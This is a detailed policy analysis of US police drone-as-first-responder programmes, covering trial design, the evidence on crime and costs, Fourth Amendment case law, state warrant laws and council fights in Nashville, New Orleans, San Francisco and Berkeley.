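San Francisco's police have planned their own trial, for lower-priority calls. Carolyn Coles, who is affiliated with the department, registered the design in a public registry of randomised trials in March (*Trial Phoenix*, Coles 2026). This is therefore an internal evaluation, but registering the outcomes in advance makes it harder to pick favourable ones later.

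Commanders chose one district to receive drones and another for comparison. When an eligible call comes in from the drone district, the pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send a drone. That produces three groups: calls assigned a drone, other eligible calls in the same district, and similar calls in the comparison district. Analysts can use them to separate two effects:

direct effect = drone calls − other calls in the drone district

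relief for other calls = other calls in the drone district − calls in the comparison district

The estimate of the direct effect relies on differences that arose by chance. The estimate of relief is weaker because commanders chose the districts partly for feasibility, so the districts may differ for reasons unrelated to drones.

The main outcomes are the time from the call until police clear it, the wait between dispatch and arrival, and how the call ends. If a drone's arrival counts, the wait will almost certainly be shorter with drones. How calls end is more informative, especially if analysts also check whether the same caller rings again, which is not a registered outcome.

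Coles expected about 2,500 calls a month in the drone district for three months. An even split would put about 3,750 calls in each group there, enough to detect a difference of roughly three percentage points in how calls end. It would also require 1,250 drone responses a month in that district, about twice the whole department's monthly flights in early 2026. Drones may therefore be unavailable for many of the calls randomly assigned to them. A fair comparison would still count those calls in the drone group, because dropping them would bring back the selection bias that random assignment is meant to remove.

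The design's weakest point is that the pilots flip the coin themselves. A pilot who wants to see a particular call could flip again without anyone knowing. A computer could do the random selection instead and keep a record of it.

The trial will measure officer safety indirectly, as a secondary outcome. Coles plans to compare the types of calls in which officers are injured with the types that drones have handled in place of officers. This would show whether drones are taking over dangerous calls, but it would not show whether fewer officers are injured.

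The drone flights were due to run from 18 May to 31 August 2026. But in June the police told Mission Local that they would launch a drone-first-responder pilot in SoMa in the autumn. Mission Local's article doesn't mention Trial Phoenix, but if this is the same project, it has been delayed. No results appear to be public.

With an autumn start, any comparison with earlier months or another district would also mix the drones' effect with other changes at the police station that covers SoMa. The station was due to take on more territory on 1 October, which officials expected to raise its calls by 23%, and its patrol staff had already grown from 91 to 111. The coin-flip comparison would still work because both groups of calls would come from the same enlarged district.

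Dorsey told Mission Local that research backs police drone programmes and pointed to a post on the website of the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The post is labelled "sponsored content" and links prominently to Skydio's marketing.

### Crime and clearance rates

*San Francisco's New Public Safety Drone Program Leading to Arrests*, issued by the city under Mayor London Breed, credits the drones with producing arrests and prosecutions, and with helping to "continue San Francisco's record of decade-low levels of crime". The word "continue" implies that crime was already low before the drones arrived, which weakens the case for crediting them. The drones were also part of a larger package of new police technology, so any later fall in crime could have several causes.

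Where police first sent the drones can also affect how much crime appears to fall. Commander Thomas Maguire told a conference session covered by Police1 that the programme began around Fisherman's Wharf because the area had many car break-ins. If police choose a place when its crime is unusually high, crime there tends to fall afterwards whatever they do. For example, if an area averages 100 break-ins a month and drones arrive after a month with 130, a return to the average would be a 23% drop.

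Arrest counts have a similar weakness, because they combine suspects who would have escaped without a drone and suspects officers would have caught anyway. Chula Vista's police say drones assisted in 3,038 arrests over more than 20,000 calls, or about 15% of calls. In Schenectady, the share is between 5% and 6% of flights.

Maftah tried a comparison that could have cut the other way. It uses San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually through an arrest. Maftah divided crimes into those that drew many drone flights and those that drew few or none, then calculated how much each clearance rate changed from year to year:

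| Crime | Drone use | Change, 2023 to 2024 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | High | +12.1% | +1.2% |
| Assault | High | +264.0% | −1.1% |
| Burglary | High | +11.1% | +30.0% |
| **Average** | **High** | **+95.7%** | **+10.0%** |
| Rape | Low or none | +17.2% | +30.6% |
| Human trafficking (involuntary servitude) | Low or none | +19.4% | +31.0% |
| Arson | Low or none | −14.8% | +198.9% |
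| Larceny | Low or none | +128.6% | +8.7% |
| **Average** | **Low or none** | **+37.6%** | **+67.3%** |

Maftah writes in the summary that clearance improved by 10 percentage points for the high-drone crimes and 67.3 percentage points for the control group, but both figures are averages of percentage changes. A clearance rate that rises from 5% to 10% gains 5 percentage points but grows by 100%, so a few extra arrests can produce a huge percentage increase for a crime that police rarely solve.

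Arson accounts for most of the gap between the control group and the high-drone group. Excluding it lowers the control group's average for 2024 to 2025 from 67.3% to 23.4%. Excluding assault, the other extreme case, raises the high-drone average from 10.0% to 15.6%. With both excluded, the gap shrinks from 57 points to 8.

Maftah also measured "acceleration", the second year's change minus the first year's. The high-drone crimes did far worse (−85.7) than the control group (+29.7). Without assault and arson, the result reverses, to +4.0 for the high-drone crimes and −31.6 for the control group. Because the finding depends so much on two crimes, it is weak evidence for or against the drones.

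The groups also overlap. San Francisco's drones started flying in 2024, so the "pre-drone" change from 2023 to 2024 includes some months of flights. Larceny is in the low-drone group, which serves as the control, but the FBI's standard crime definitions count thefts from cars as larceny. If San Francisco's figures follow those definitions, the control group includes the crime that police first used drones to tackle.

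Maftah calls the comparison descriptive rather than causal, and notes that changes in reporting, prosecution or other policies could explain the gap. Clearance rates did not obviously jump for the crimes police sent the most drones to. This is a fair reply to departments that promise such a jump, but it is not evidence that drones make police worse at solving crimes.

A better study would follow individual crimes. For example, it could compare burglaries reported while the nearest drone was free with similar burglaries reported while that drone was out on another call. Chance largely determines which burglaries fall in each group, so a difference in arrests would be much easier to attribute to the drone.

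### Use of force and injuries

The usual argument for drones as a safety measure is that officers who know what they are facing are less likely to shoot. Government Technology describes a Chula Vista call about a man waving a gun outside a taco restaurant. The drone's camera showed him lighting a cigarette with the object, and the pilot told the approaching officers that it was a novelty lighter.

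Nearly all the evidence that drones prevent dangerous confrontations comes from plausible stories like this one, and departments have little reason to publicise a case in which the video misled someone. A pilot who mistakes a phone for a gun from 200 feet could make officers more likely to shoot. Maftah rates the evidence on de-escalation and force as anecdotal, and contrasts it with the stronger results of Denver's STAR programme, which sends mental health and medical staff to some calls instead of police. Mourtgos suggested that drones might reduce force by helping officers approach an armed robbery suspect, but the published account of the Maryland trial includes no results on force or injuries.

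A study of force needs to be much larger than a study of arrival times. Suppose officers use force on 1 in every 1,000 calls and drones cut that in half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 47,000 calls with drones and as many without. If they studied only high-risk calls, and officers used force on 2% of those, they would need about 2,300 in each group. Even that is several times the 652 deployments in Maryland. A few large departments could reach that number by pooling their records, if they also recorded comparable calls without drones.

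The effect of drones on injuries to the public is even harder to study. Dorsey said drones could reduce police car chases but gave no figures. The claim is plausible, and fewer chases would protect bystanders. CJTTEC mentions delivering defibrillators or naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdoses, as a possible use. The use of drones to find people is better documented. Bloomington's drones helped locate 52 people during 396 calls, and Skydio says two Los Angeles drones helped find a missing five-year-old in under five minutes. It is unknown how much longer it would have taken to find these people on foot.

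### What the programmes cost

St. Paul paid about $350,000 for three drones and their rooftop docks, according to Hoodline (2026). Berkeley's police estimated $277,000 a year for a drone lease and radar, plus start-up costs, including $72,000 to train 12 pilots. Maftah found that the estimate left out mobile data, video storage and replacement drones.

Staff can cost more than the aircraft. Maftah writes that Chula Vista tried and failed to absorb the salaries into its existing budget, and that the city council then approved $1.5 million a year. If that covers the whole programme, and the department keeps flying about 230 missions a month, each mission costs about $540. If 24% of missions avoid an officer's visit, each avoided visit costs about $2,300. Two officers who spend an hour on a call probably cost the city a few hundred dollars, so the avoided visits would pay for only a small part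 of the programme.

A busier programme can use less staff time per flight. The Las Vegas police slides list two sergeants, six officers and ten civilians in the drone unit, and Skydio says the department averages about 1,700 flights a month. If each person works 160 hours a month, each flight takes about 1.7 staff hours. Las Vegas doesn't give the share of calls closed without an officer. If it were 20%, each officer visit saved would take about 8.5 hours of drone staff time. An hour of civilian time usually costs less than an hour of officer time. The staff time would be higher if patrol officers outside the unit made some of the flights.

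Catching suspects quickly might save more officer time. Police Chief Magazine claims that a capture within the first ten minutes of a call could easily save four to eight hours. Its example is a half-hour search in which four to six officers hold a perimeter while a dog handler and a cover officer look for the suspect, but those six to eight people would spend only three to four hours in total. The example also leaves out the pilot's time and the flights on which the drone finds nobody.

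## What courts and statutes say about watching from the air

The federal waiver sets no conditions on filming, so limits on what police may watch by drone come from the US Constitution and state and local law. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a judge's warrant to search. The main legal dispute is therefore whether filming from the air counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have decided what counts as a search mostly by asking whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

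The Supreme Court has never ruled on police use of drones, so lower courts have to reason from its decisions about airplanes, helicopters, heat sensors and location tracking. The latest of those decisions is from June 2026.

### Aeroplanes and helicopters

In 1982 police in Santa Clara, California, received a tip about marijuana in a back garden. A 10-foot fence blocked their view, so two officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants and used what they had seen to get a warrant. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the flight was not a search, because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing. It made no difference that the officers had flown over specifically to look at that garden.

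The ruling covers what officers can see with the naked eye. One officer also took a photograph, but nobody raised it as a separate issue, so the justices did not decide whether using a camera would change the result. On the same day, they allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air with a mapping camera, though a factory has less privacy than a home.

Three years later, in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a search by a sheriff's helicopter in Pasco County, Florida. An officer circling at 400 feet had seen marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The Court again ruled for the police, five votes to four, but the five did not agree on why. Four of them relied on FAA rules that let helicopters fly at that height.

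Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, objected that FAA rules exist for air safety, not privacy. She thought the test was whether members of the public fly at the height in question often enough that people should expect to be seen. Riley lost because he had offered no evidence that they don't. O'Connor added that flights below 400 feet might be rare enough to change the result. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that a majority of the Court now thought actual public air traffic mattered more than FAA permission.

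The shielded waiver ordinarily keeps police drones at or below 200 feet to separate them from aeroplanes, but O'Connor doubted that police could watch a home from such heights without a warrant. More police flights would not strengthen the police's case, because both O'Connor and Brennan excluded police traffic from the count of public flights. Delivery drones might count, and the proposed Part 108 rule would bring more of them. But a delivery drone carries no passenger to look down, and no court has settled whether its camera counts as a member of the public.

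Brennan also asked the other justices to imagine a helicopter that could hover over a courtyard without noise, wind or dust while police learned what people were reading and who had come to dinner. This was hypothetical in 1989, but modern drones are close enough to silent that his question now needs an answer.

### Heat sensors and zoom lenses

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search. According to a summary by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the justices reasoned that the agents had used a device not in "general public use" to learn about the inside of a home.

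Many police drones carry thermal cameras, and a pilot who used one to look for unusual heat in a roof would be doing much the same as the agents in *Kyllo*. Police could argue that the *Kyllo* rule no longer applies because anyone can now buy a thermal camera, which puts the technology in "general public use". Accepting that argument would make the privacy of a home depend on which devices are on sale, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's aim of preserving the privacy people had when the amendment was adopted. The law is also less clear on using a thermal camera to find a person in a dark garden than on using one to measure heat from the wall of a house.

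State courts can give more protection under their own constitutions. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that state troopers needed a warrant to take zoom-lens photographs of the area around a home from an aircraft. None of the five justices dissented, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom-lens aerial photos of residents' lawns*. Justice Peter Maassen would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, even without a zoom lens. The state's public safety department replied that its drone programme had always stayed within the limits the court described.

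Oregon's Court of Appeals also ruled against state police in July 2025, because they had used an aerial camera without a warrant to investigate an illegal marijuana operation. The West Linn Tidings' *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* (2025) reports that the court objected to "technologically-enhanced surveillance". Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, but both concern enhanced cameras, the main difference between a drone and the officers over Santa Clara.

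### Following someone over time

A different line of cases concerns tracking people's movements. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, since anyone on the road could have seen the car. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a car by GPS for 28 days, and five justices agreed that monitoring of that length intrudes on privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records. Phone companies keep such records on everyone, so police could pick a suspect and trace that person's past movements. The majority added that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

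The closest case to a drone fleet came from Baltimore, where in 2020 a contractor flew planes for up to 12 hours a day. Their cameras photographed about 32 square miles every second and covered roughly 90% of the city. Each person appeared as a single pixel. After a serious crime, analysts tracked these dots to and from the scene and gave detectives a report. A three-judge panel accepted this as short-term tracking of anonymous dots in public, according to the legal blog post *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021).

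In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit reversed that decision by eight votes to seven. The majority held that looking up the stored images was a search and that running the programme without a warrant was unconstitutional. Analysts could follow a dot to a house, wait for it to come out the next day, and compare its route with street cameras and plate readers. The majority cited research on phone records in which four random location points were enough to single out 95% of people, and noted that the city kept the images for at least 45 days.

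One of the dissenters, Judge Paul Niemeyer, called the majority opinion the most stunning judicial overreach in his 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The ruling was decided by one vote and binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 decision

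The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) changes the argument about drones, although the case is about phones. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's location records for every phone within 150 metres of the bank. They narrowed the 19 phones to three and charged one of the owners. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search.

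Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that the Fourth Amendment has no exception for tracking someone for only a few hours. Police had picked their two hours from a database that recorded everyone's movements all the time, and selecting a short period in hindsight did not make the intrusion minor. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's property. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was adequate back to the Fourth Circuit.

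The three dissenters thought the ruling went much too far. Justice Samuel Alito complained that police would now need a warrant for any phone location data from a third party, however brief or innocuous the request (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Gorsuch voted with the majority but asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour should be a search when having an officer tail them for an hour is not.

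Kagan's answer to that question helps both sides of the drone debate. A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, whereas the car in *Knotts* was on public roads. Police can argue that a drone over a street resembles the car, not the phone. Their opponents can argue that stored drone video is a database police search with hindsight, and that the Supreme Court has just refused to excuse such a search for being short. Both arguments now apply to the Baltimore ruling, because the planes recorded only outdoor movement, but nearly all of it.

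### Why drone cases rarely reach the main question

In Michigan, Long Lake Township used a drone to photograph Todd and Heather Maxon's property for a zoning case about old cars. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for limited government, says the township did this three times without a warrant or Todd Maxon's knowledge. The state's Court of Appeals first held that the photography was a search. In May 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the township without deciding whether the flights were lawful. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct in criminal cases, and the justices held that exclusion did not apply in a civil zoning dispute. The couple's lawyers, the Institute for Justice (2024), called the result "a giant loophole".

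Keni Mae Meyer's case in Sonoma County, California, failed even earlier. County inspectors flew drones over Meyer's rural home between 2020 and 2023, once while Meyer was partly undressed outdoors, and the building violations they recorded led to a judgment of more than $375,000. According to Kim's *Modern Drone Surveillance*, a federal judge dismissed Meyer's lawsuit in July 2025 because it lacked detail about what particular flights had recorded. The county held most of that information. The judge allowed Meyer to refile but added that individual officials would probably have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

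As Kim argues, courts dismiss cases because the law is unclear, which keeps it unclear. But qualified immunity does not block a request for a court order to stop the flights, and a criminal defendant can challenge drone evidence without proving damages. Other Sonoma residents sued the county in June 2025, relying on California's constitutional right to privacy. Their lawyer told Law360 that one of them had learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bath and shower.

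The people with the best privacy claims are the least likely to bring them. A bystander in a police drone video usually faces no charge, so has no evidence to challenge, and may never know about the flight.

### A drone answering one emergency call

Police have their strongest legal case when they send a drone to an emergency call. If a caller reports a man with a gun in a parking lot, the drone films what any passer-by could see, and under *Knotts* officers could follow the man's car afterwards. Even if the drone has to look into a fenced yard or a window, courts allow searches without a warrant when an emergency makes them reasonable. The court in *Chatrie* expressly kept that exception.

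An emergency, however, justifies only the search needed to respond to it. A pilot who finds the injured person and then spends ten minutes examining the neighbours' sheds needs another justification. The emergency exception also covers few of the calls about loud music and minor disturbances that appear in flight logs. For the others, police would have to argue that the flight was not a search. That argument is easy to make for a flight over a street but much harder for one 200 feet above a garden.

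Views through windows are harder still to judge. Jay Stanley of the ACLU thinks it "pretty clear" that a police drone hovering outside a second-storey window in a suburban back garden would violate the Fourth Amendment. Stanley is less sure about a dense city, where neighbours can already see into each other's flats. Stanley's view of the suburban case is persuasive, at least when there is no emergency, because the public has no ordinary way to be outside that window.

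In cities, privacy depends on what the neighbours can actually see. Someone across the street may notice that a person is at home but could not read that person's phone screen, which a drone with a powerful zoom might be able to do. A thirtieth-floor flat with nothing opposite is also more private than a suburban bedroom, however dense the city around it. A court that considered only the type of neighbourhood would miss both points.

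### A back garden on the way to a call

Suppose a drone flies over a fenced garden on its way to a robbery and its camera records someone sunbathing. The police would cite the remark in *Ciraolo* that officers need not "shield their eyes" when they pass a home. They would also argue that the drone was there for only a few seconds, that nobody aimed the camera at the garden, and that a rule against crossing gardens would ground every drone in a residential area.

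The resident can reply that video, unlike an officer's glance, leaves a copy that someone can later replay, pause and enlarge, which neither of the 1980s rulings considered. The drone was probably also lower than the aircraft in either case. Police cannot defend the recording by saying they were not looking for anything, because the justices in *Ciraolo* treated the purpose of the flight as irrelevant. Nor does it help that the video showed nothing of interest, since *Chatrie* repeats the rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts.

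A court would probably accept a drone briefly crossing over a resident's garden, but would be more troubled if the pilot slowed down, zoomed in or later searched the video for evidence against the resident. The Supreme Court has not drawn a line between these cases. A department can largely avoid the problem by keeping the camera raised or not recording until the drone reaches its destination.

### A fleet that stores its video

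The Baltimore decision is the best authority for people who object to a large archive of drone video. If police could enter a car's description and see everywhere their drones had filmed it over a month, they would be doing what the analysts in Baltimore did. The Fourth Circuit treated access to the stored data as a search, so a similar ruling might let a department keep its video but require a warrant to reconstruct someone's movements.

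The police reply is that a drone fleet records far less. The difference in scale is enormous:

coverage = hours of recording × area in the picture

Baltimore's planes recorded 32 square miles at a time for 1,916.6 hours over six months, or about 61,000 square-mile-hours. San Francisco's police make about 600 drone flights a month. If each lasts nine minutes, the average for the leaked flights, they total 540 hours in six months. If the camera usually covers a square a tenth of a mile on each side, that is 5.4 square-mile-hours, about one eleven-thousandth of Baltimore's total. Most residents would appear rarely, if at all, in an archive of these drone flights.

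But the drone video shows faces and cars instead of dots, and departments can combine it with plate readers and fixed cameras. A person who lives near a busy launch site might also appear much more often than average. State courts have started to address this kind of partial coverage. Kim cites a 2020 Massachusetts ruling that a few plate readers did not violate a driver's privacy but that enough of them, in enough places, would. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2021 that three months of continuous filming of a fenced garden from a utility pole was a search. That same year, a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled the other way in *United States v. Tuggle*, a case about roughly 18 months of pole-camera video of a house.

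For now, an ordinary archive of video from scattered flights is probably lawful, and a system that could follow most people through a city probably is not. Nobody can say how many drones or days of stored video would turn the first into the second.

### State laws that require a warrant

In StateScoop's *'Drones as first responders' programs need guardrails, says ACLU*, Stanley said that courts might be less clear about drones than about Baltimore's planes, so lawmakers should act first. Several states already have laws that ban police drone flights without a warrant, with listed exceptions. Under these laws, the dispute is over whether a flight fits an exception rather than whether it is a search.

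| State | Emergency exception | Other flights allowed without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (2013, amended 2021) | Swift action needed to prevent danger to life or serious property damage, or a suspect's escape | Crowds of 50 or more, crime scenes, crashes, traffic management |
| Illinois (2013, amended 2023) | Similar to Florida's, for up to 48 hours | Some public events; dispatched calls, if the only aim is to find or help victims or coordinate the response |
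| Minnesota (2020) | Risk of death or bodily harm | Public areas, on reasonable suspicion of a crime; events with a heightened safety risk |

The table gives only the main exceptions. The clearest example of a law rewritten for drone response is Illinois's, which the Drones as First Responders Act amended in 2023. The new wording is still narrow. Police can use it to send a drone to find someone hurt in a crash, but they need a different exception to follow a suspect.

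These laws would rule out some of the flights in California's logs. A drone sent to a noise complaint would probably not fit the exceptions in Florida or Illinois, because nobody is in danger and there is no victim to find. In Minnesota, the drone could film a public street only if police reasonably suspected a crime.

A strict emergency rule would prevent some routine flights that some police consider useful. Captain Darin Hull of Cobb County, Georgia, told StateScoop that a nearby department sent a drone to check an illegally parked car. He said this freed officers for other work and removed any chance of a confrontation between an armed officer and the driver.

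Statutes can also provide remedies that the courts have not. Florida bars illegally collected drone evidence from criminal trials and lets people sue the agency. Law360 reports that Minnesota police must delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation. This deletion rule does more to prevent a long record of people's movements than an unsettled constitutional rule can, because little video remains to search after a week.

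Police in Oregon have sought looser rules. The West Linn Tidings describes a 2025 legislative fight over a bill that would have given them more power to use drones.

### Notice and approval in California

California has no general statute requiring a warrant for police drones. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed such a bill in 2014. Maftah's review for Berkeley instead lists the state constitution's privacy clause, an electronic privacy law called CalECPA, and Assembly Bill 481. CalECPA generally requires police to get a warrant before taking information from someone's phone, so it would cover the use of a drone to locate phones, but not to record ordinary video.

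AB 481, which took effect in 2022, classes drones as military equipment, along with armoured vehicles and some weapons. Before a police department acquires any of this equipment, it must publish a proposed policy on its use, and the city council or other governing body must approve that policy in public. The council must find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety goals and that the policy protects civil rights. Police then report every year on how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the council decides whether to renew its approval.

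EFF values AB 481 because residents can object before anyone signs a contract. EFF's Beryl Lipton has warned in Law360 that police can avoid rules tied to purchasing by accepting private donations, but AB 481 also covers donations, loans and leases. Read literally, it would apply to a manufacturer's free trial.

The law allows a council to approve a permissive policy and does not itself restrict what a drone films or how long police keep the video. It also leaves the council to judge whether drones are necessary, often using figures from the police department that wants them.

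### Who can see the video: the Castañares case

Arturo Castañares, who publishes a Spanish-language newspaper near San Diego, asked Chula Vista in 2021 for a month of video from its drone programme. The city refused, and he sued. California's Public Records Act lets police withhold records of investigations, and the city argued that all the video fell into that category.

Castañares's lawyer, Cory Briggs, saw a contradiction in the city's position. Police send the drone before they know whether there is anything to investigate, and the call might be about a cat in a tree. A trial judge sided with the city, but in December 2023 a state appeals court rejected the blanket exemption. It divided the video into three groups:

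- video that belongs to an investigation file, which police can withhold
- video of police checking whether someone has broken or is about to break the law, which they can also withhold
- video of other inquiries, such as a report of a stranded driver, which the investigation exemption does not cover

The city asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision, and by February 2026 the court had refused, Law360 reports. The appeals court's decision therefore stands and guides trial courts throughout the state. It does not make the whole archive public. The largest share of flights probably falls into the first two groups, and a city can still argue that other exemptions apply, for example because a video shows someone's home or would take too long to edit.

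Chula Vista said it had withheld the video to protect residents' privacy. Publishing a recording of a medical emergency could indeed hurt the person in it more than the flight did. But if nobody outside the department can see any video, residents can't check where the camera pointed. A judge or an independent auditor could review a sample without publishing it, which would largely address both concerns.

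### Bills in Congress

No federal statute requires local police to get a warrant before they fly a drone, though members of Congress have proposed one several times since 2012. The DRONE Act of 2025, as introduced in the House, would let police departments spend federal law enforcement grants on buying and operating drones. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

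## What cities and residents have decided

In many states, city councils set most of the limits on police drones. Some councils have had to do this after the drones were already flying.

### Nashville's trial without a vote

Nashville's code requires the Metro Council to approve surveillance technology before police acquire or use it. On 26 May 2026 the city's police began a DFR trial without a council vote. Skydio lent them three drones, which flew from the roof of the Madison police station to calls within about two miles. According to the Metro Nashville Community Review Board's *MNPD's Drones as First Responder Trial Program* (2026), the police did not tell council member Emily Benedict about the trial, although seven flights later crossed the edge of Benedict's district.

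Mayor Freddie O'Connell and the city's lawyers relied on an exemption for technology that police use "on a temporary basis". The exemption also requires an emergency, a warrant, or a criminal investigation supported by reasonable suspicion. The mayor's spokesperson told the Nashville Scene (2026) that most flights responded to emergencies such as a crime in progress.

The flight log supports this only in part. The review board counted 281 flights by 24 July, including 22 to a person with a weapon and four to reports of shots fired. But the largest category was "disorderly person", with 64 flights, and another 23 went to car accidents logged as property damage, which are hard to describe as criminal investigations or emergencies.

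On 28 July twelve council members filed a bill to narrow the exemption to active shooters, hostage situations and declared emergencies. Police Chief John Drake replied that the bill would ban most of the department's drone work, including searches for missing children and the mapping of fatal crashes. The bill as filed did cover the 34 drones the department already owned for jobs like these.

The police announced on 6 August that the trial would end, and it ended the next day after 30 flight days. The Appeal linked the decision to public outcry. But the department had said in May that the trial would last 30 to 45 flight days, so it may simply have ended the trial at the minimum planned length.

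NewsChannel 5's *Police drone bill advances in Nashville amid debate over surveillance* reports that the council then amended the bill to allow searches for missing people. The council passed it 27–3 on 1 September. According to Metro Council Watch's *BL2026-1498* (2026), police can use DFR only in listed emergencies, and any continuing or pilot programme needs council approval. The ordinance also bans facial recognition, flights by outside contractors and drones that run autonomously on the city's behalf. Cameras must stay off until the drone reaches the call.

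Two of these rules could be hard to apply. A Skydio drone follows a planned route while a pilot watches, and the city's definition of "autonomously" determines whether that counts as running autonomously. The drone also needs its navigation cameras to avoid obstacles, so the camera rule makes sense only if it applies just to the main camera.

Tonya Hancock, Jennifer Webb and Jeff Eslick cast the three votes against the limits. According to the review board, 269 of the 281 flights (96%) reached their farthest point in those three members' districts. The members may have opposed the limits because their residents liked the service or because they themselves trusted the police.

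The board also found that the neighbourhoods under the flight paths were 60.5% non-white, compared with 46% for the county. The two-mile circle was 61.3% non-white, so nearly all the difference came from where the police put the dock.

### A weapons clause in New Orleans

New Orleans police have flown drones since 2024, at first under a manual that banned weapons on them. In March 2026, a committee of the French Quarter Management District voted to fund a $250,000 drone and dock for use as a first responder, according to The Lens' *NOPD floats ‘Drone as First Responder’ model, raising privacy concerns* (2026). The money came from a special district's budget, but the city council still had to approve the transfer.

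It did so on 24 June by 4 votes to 3, as 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports. The vote decided whether to start DFR, but the New Orleans City Council's *City Council Regular Meeting Summary* (2026) describes the two ordinances as moving money into the correct account.

Around the same time, the police posted a new version of their drone manual online, dated 21 June, that allowed weapons on drones with the superintendent's written approval. Eye on Surveillance, the local campaign group, noticed the clause and began calling council members. The clause disappeared on 30 June, and the version dated 1 July bans weapons again.

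The police said the June version was a draft they had presented for review. But the file name of the New Orleans Police Department's *Chapter 43.5 sUAS (drones)* (2026) includes "Effective 6 21 2026". If the date is right, the clause was in force three days before the council voted on the money. Edith Romero of Eye on Surveillance told The Appeal that the council did not know about it.

FAA rules prohibit drones that carry a dangerous weapon, so the superintendent's approval alone would not have allowed police to arm one. The manufacturer, Skydio, might not have objected. It wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in June 2026 that this had been a mistake. Bry was talking about military customers and said it was "not our place to tell them" what they can do.

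On 6 August the New Orleans City Council unanimously approved an ordinance that requires the police to publish data on drone deployments, report to the council every month and give quarterly updates, according to the council's *Council Vice President Matthew Willard Advances Ordinance to Strengthen Transparency and Oversight* (2026). The police helped develop the ordinance and welcomed it.

Romero wanted penalties for officers who fly drones for unapproved purposes. The ordinance does not restrict what the drones may do, and its public reports will depend on the department that left incident details out of 93% of earlier flight records. Critics also objected that the July manual dropped a quarterly review by the department's internal accountability bureau.

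At the end of August, Eye on Surveillance asked the council to suspend the programme. Council member Lesli Harris said the city should "take a hard look" at doing so, Axios reported, but no such measure was on the agenda.

### Patrol flights in San Francisco

San Francisco's dispute is about how far a drone programme can grow after elected officials approve it. In 2024 the Board of Supervisors approved a drone policy that covered vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and other listed uses. In its annual report for 2025, the police department disclosed about 1,122 deployments, some of them for patrol. The San Francisco Public Defender and 14 other organisations, including EFF and the ACLU of Northern California, point out that the policy did not list patrol.

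The critics compare that total of 1,122 with roughly 350 deployments "allowable" under the approved policy, but they do not explain whether 350 was a forecast, a limit or an earlier count. The total also includes training and simulations, and the critics give no separate figure for patrols. The programme clearly grew quickly, but the two numbers do not show how many flights broke the policy.

The critics' procedural argument is stronger. AB 481, the state law on police military equipment, requires the governing body to approve a new use by ordinance before it begins. The supervisors unanimously approved the 2025 report in June 2026 and authorised "continued use of the equipment" as the report described it, but they did so by resolution and after the flights. If the critics read the law correctly, the 2025 patrols lacked approval when they took place.

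Proposed police order 10.12 would go further and allow drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed". On 1 September the critics asked the city's Police Commission to reject the draft and set up a working group to rewrite it.

The department can reply that the public and its representatives have backed it twice. Voters passed Proposition E in 2024, which expanded police use of technology and limited the commission's power to add restrictions. The supervisors then approved the 2025 report knowing it included patrols. The department says a separate order already governs protests and that it is "not interested in using this tool to monitor First Amendment participants". Critics answer that this is a statement of intent, not a rule, and cite a San Francisco Chronicle report that police flew drones over the 2024 Pride celebrations for more than five hours.

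The main disagreement is over whether police need a reason before they launch a drone. When a drone responds to a call, the reported crime or emergency limits where it goes and when it should leave, whereas patrol flights let police watch first and look for a reason afterwards. Chula Vista, Corona, Culver City, Bakersfield and Woodland, all in California, prohibit or rule out patrol flights. Chula Vista has flown more than 25,000 missions, so a city can ban patrols and still run a large programme.

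### Berkeley's choice between rejection and a small pilot

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board asked the Criminal Law & Justice Center at UC Berkeley to examine the police department's DFR proposal. In February 2026, before the city council made its decision, Maftah presented the centre's advice to reject the proposal. Maftah argued that the evidence did not support the promised benefits and that the police had left out important costs. Three of the four proposed drone models were made by DJI and had been on a federal restricted list since December 2025, so the city might have to replace them early.

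Maftah also found that the draft policy was stricter than other cities' policies in several ways. It listed 13 emergency uses and required police to publish each flight within 14 days and delete video that is not evidence within 60 days. But it did not ban audio recording, control what suppliers could do with the data, or define success.

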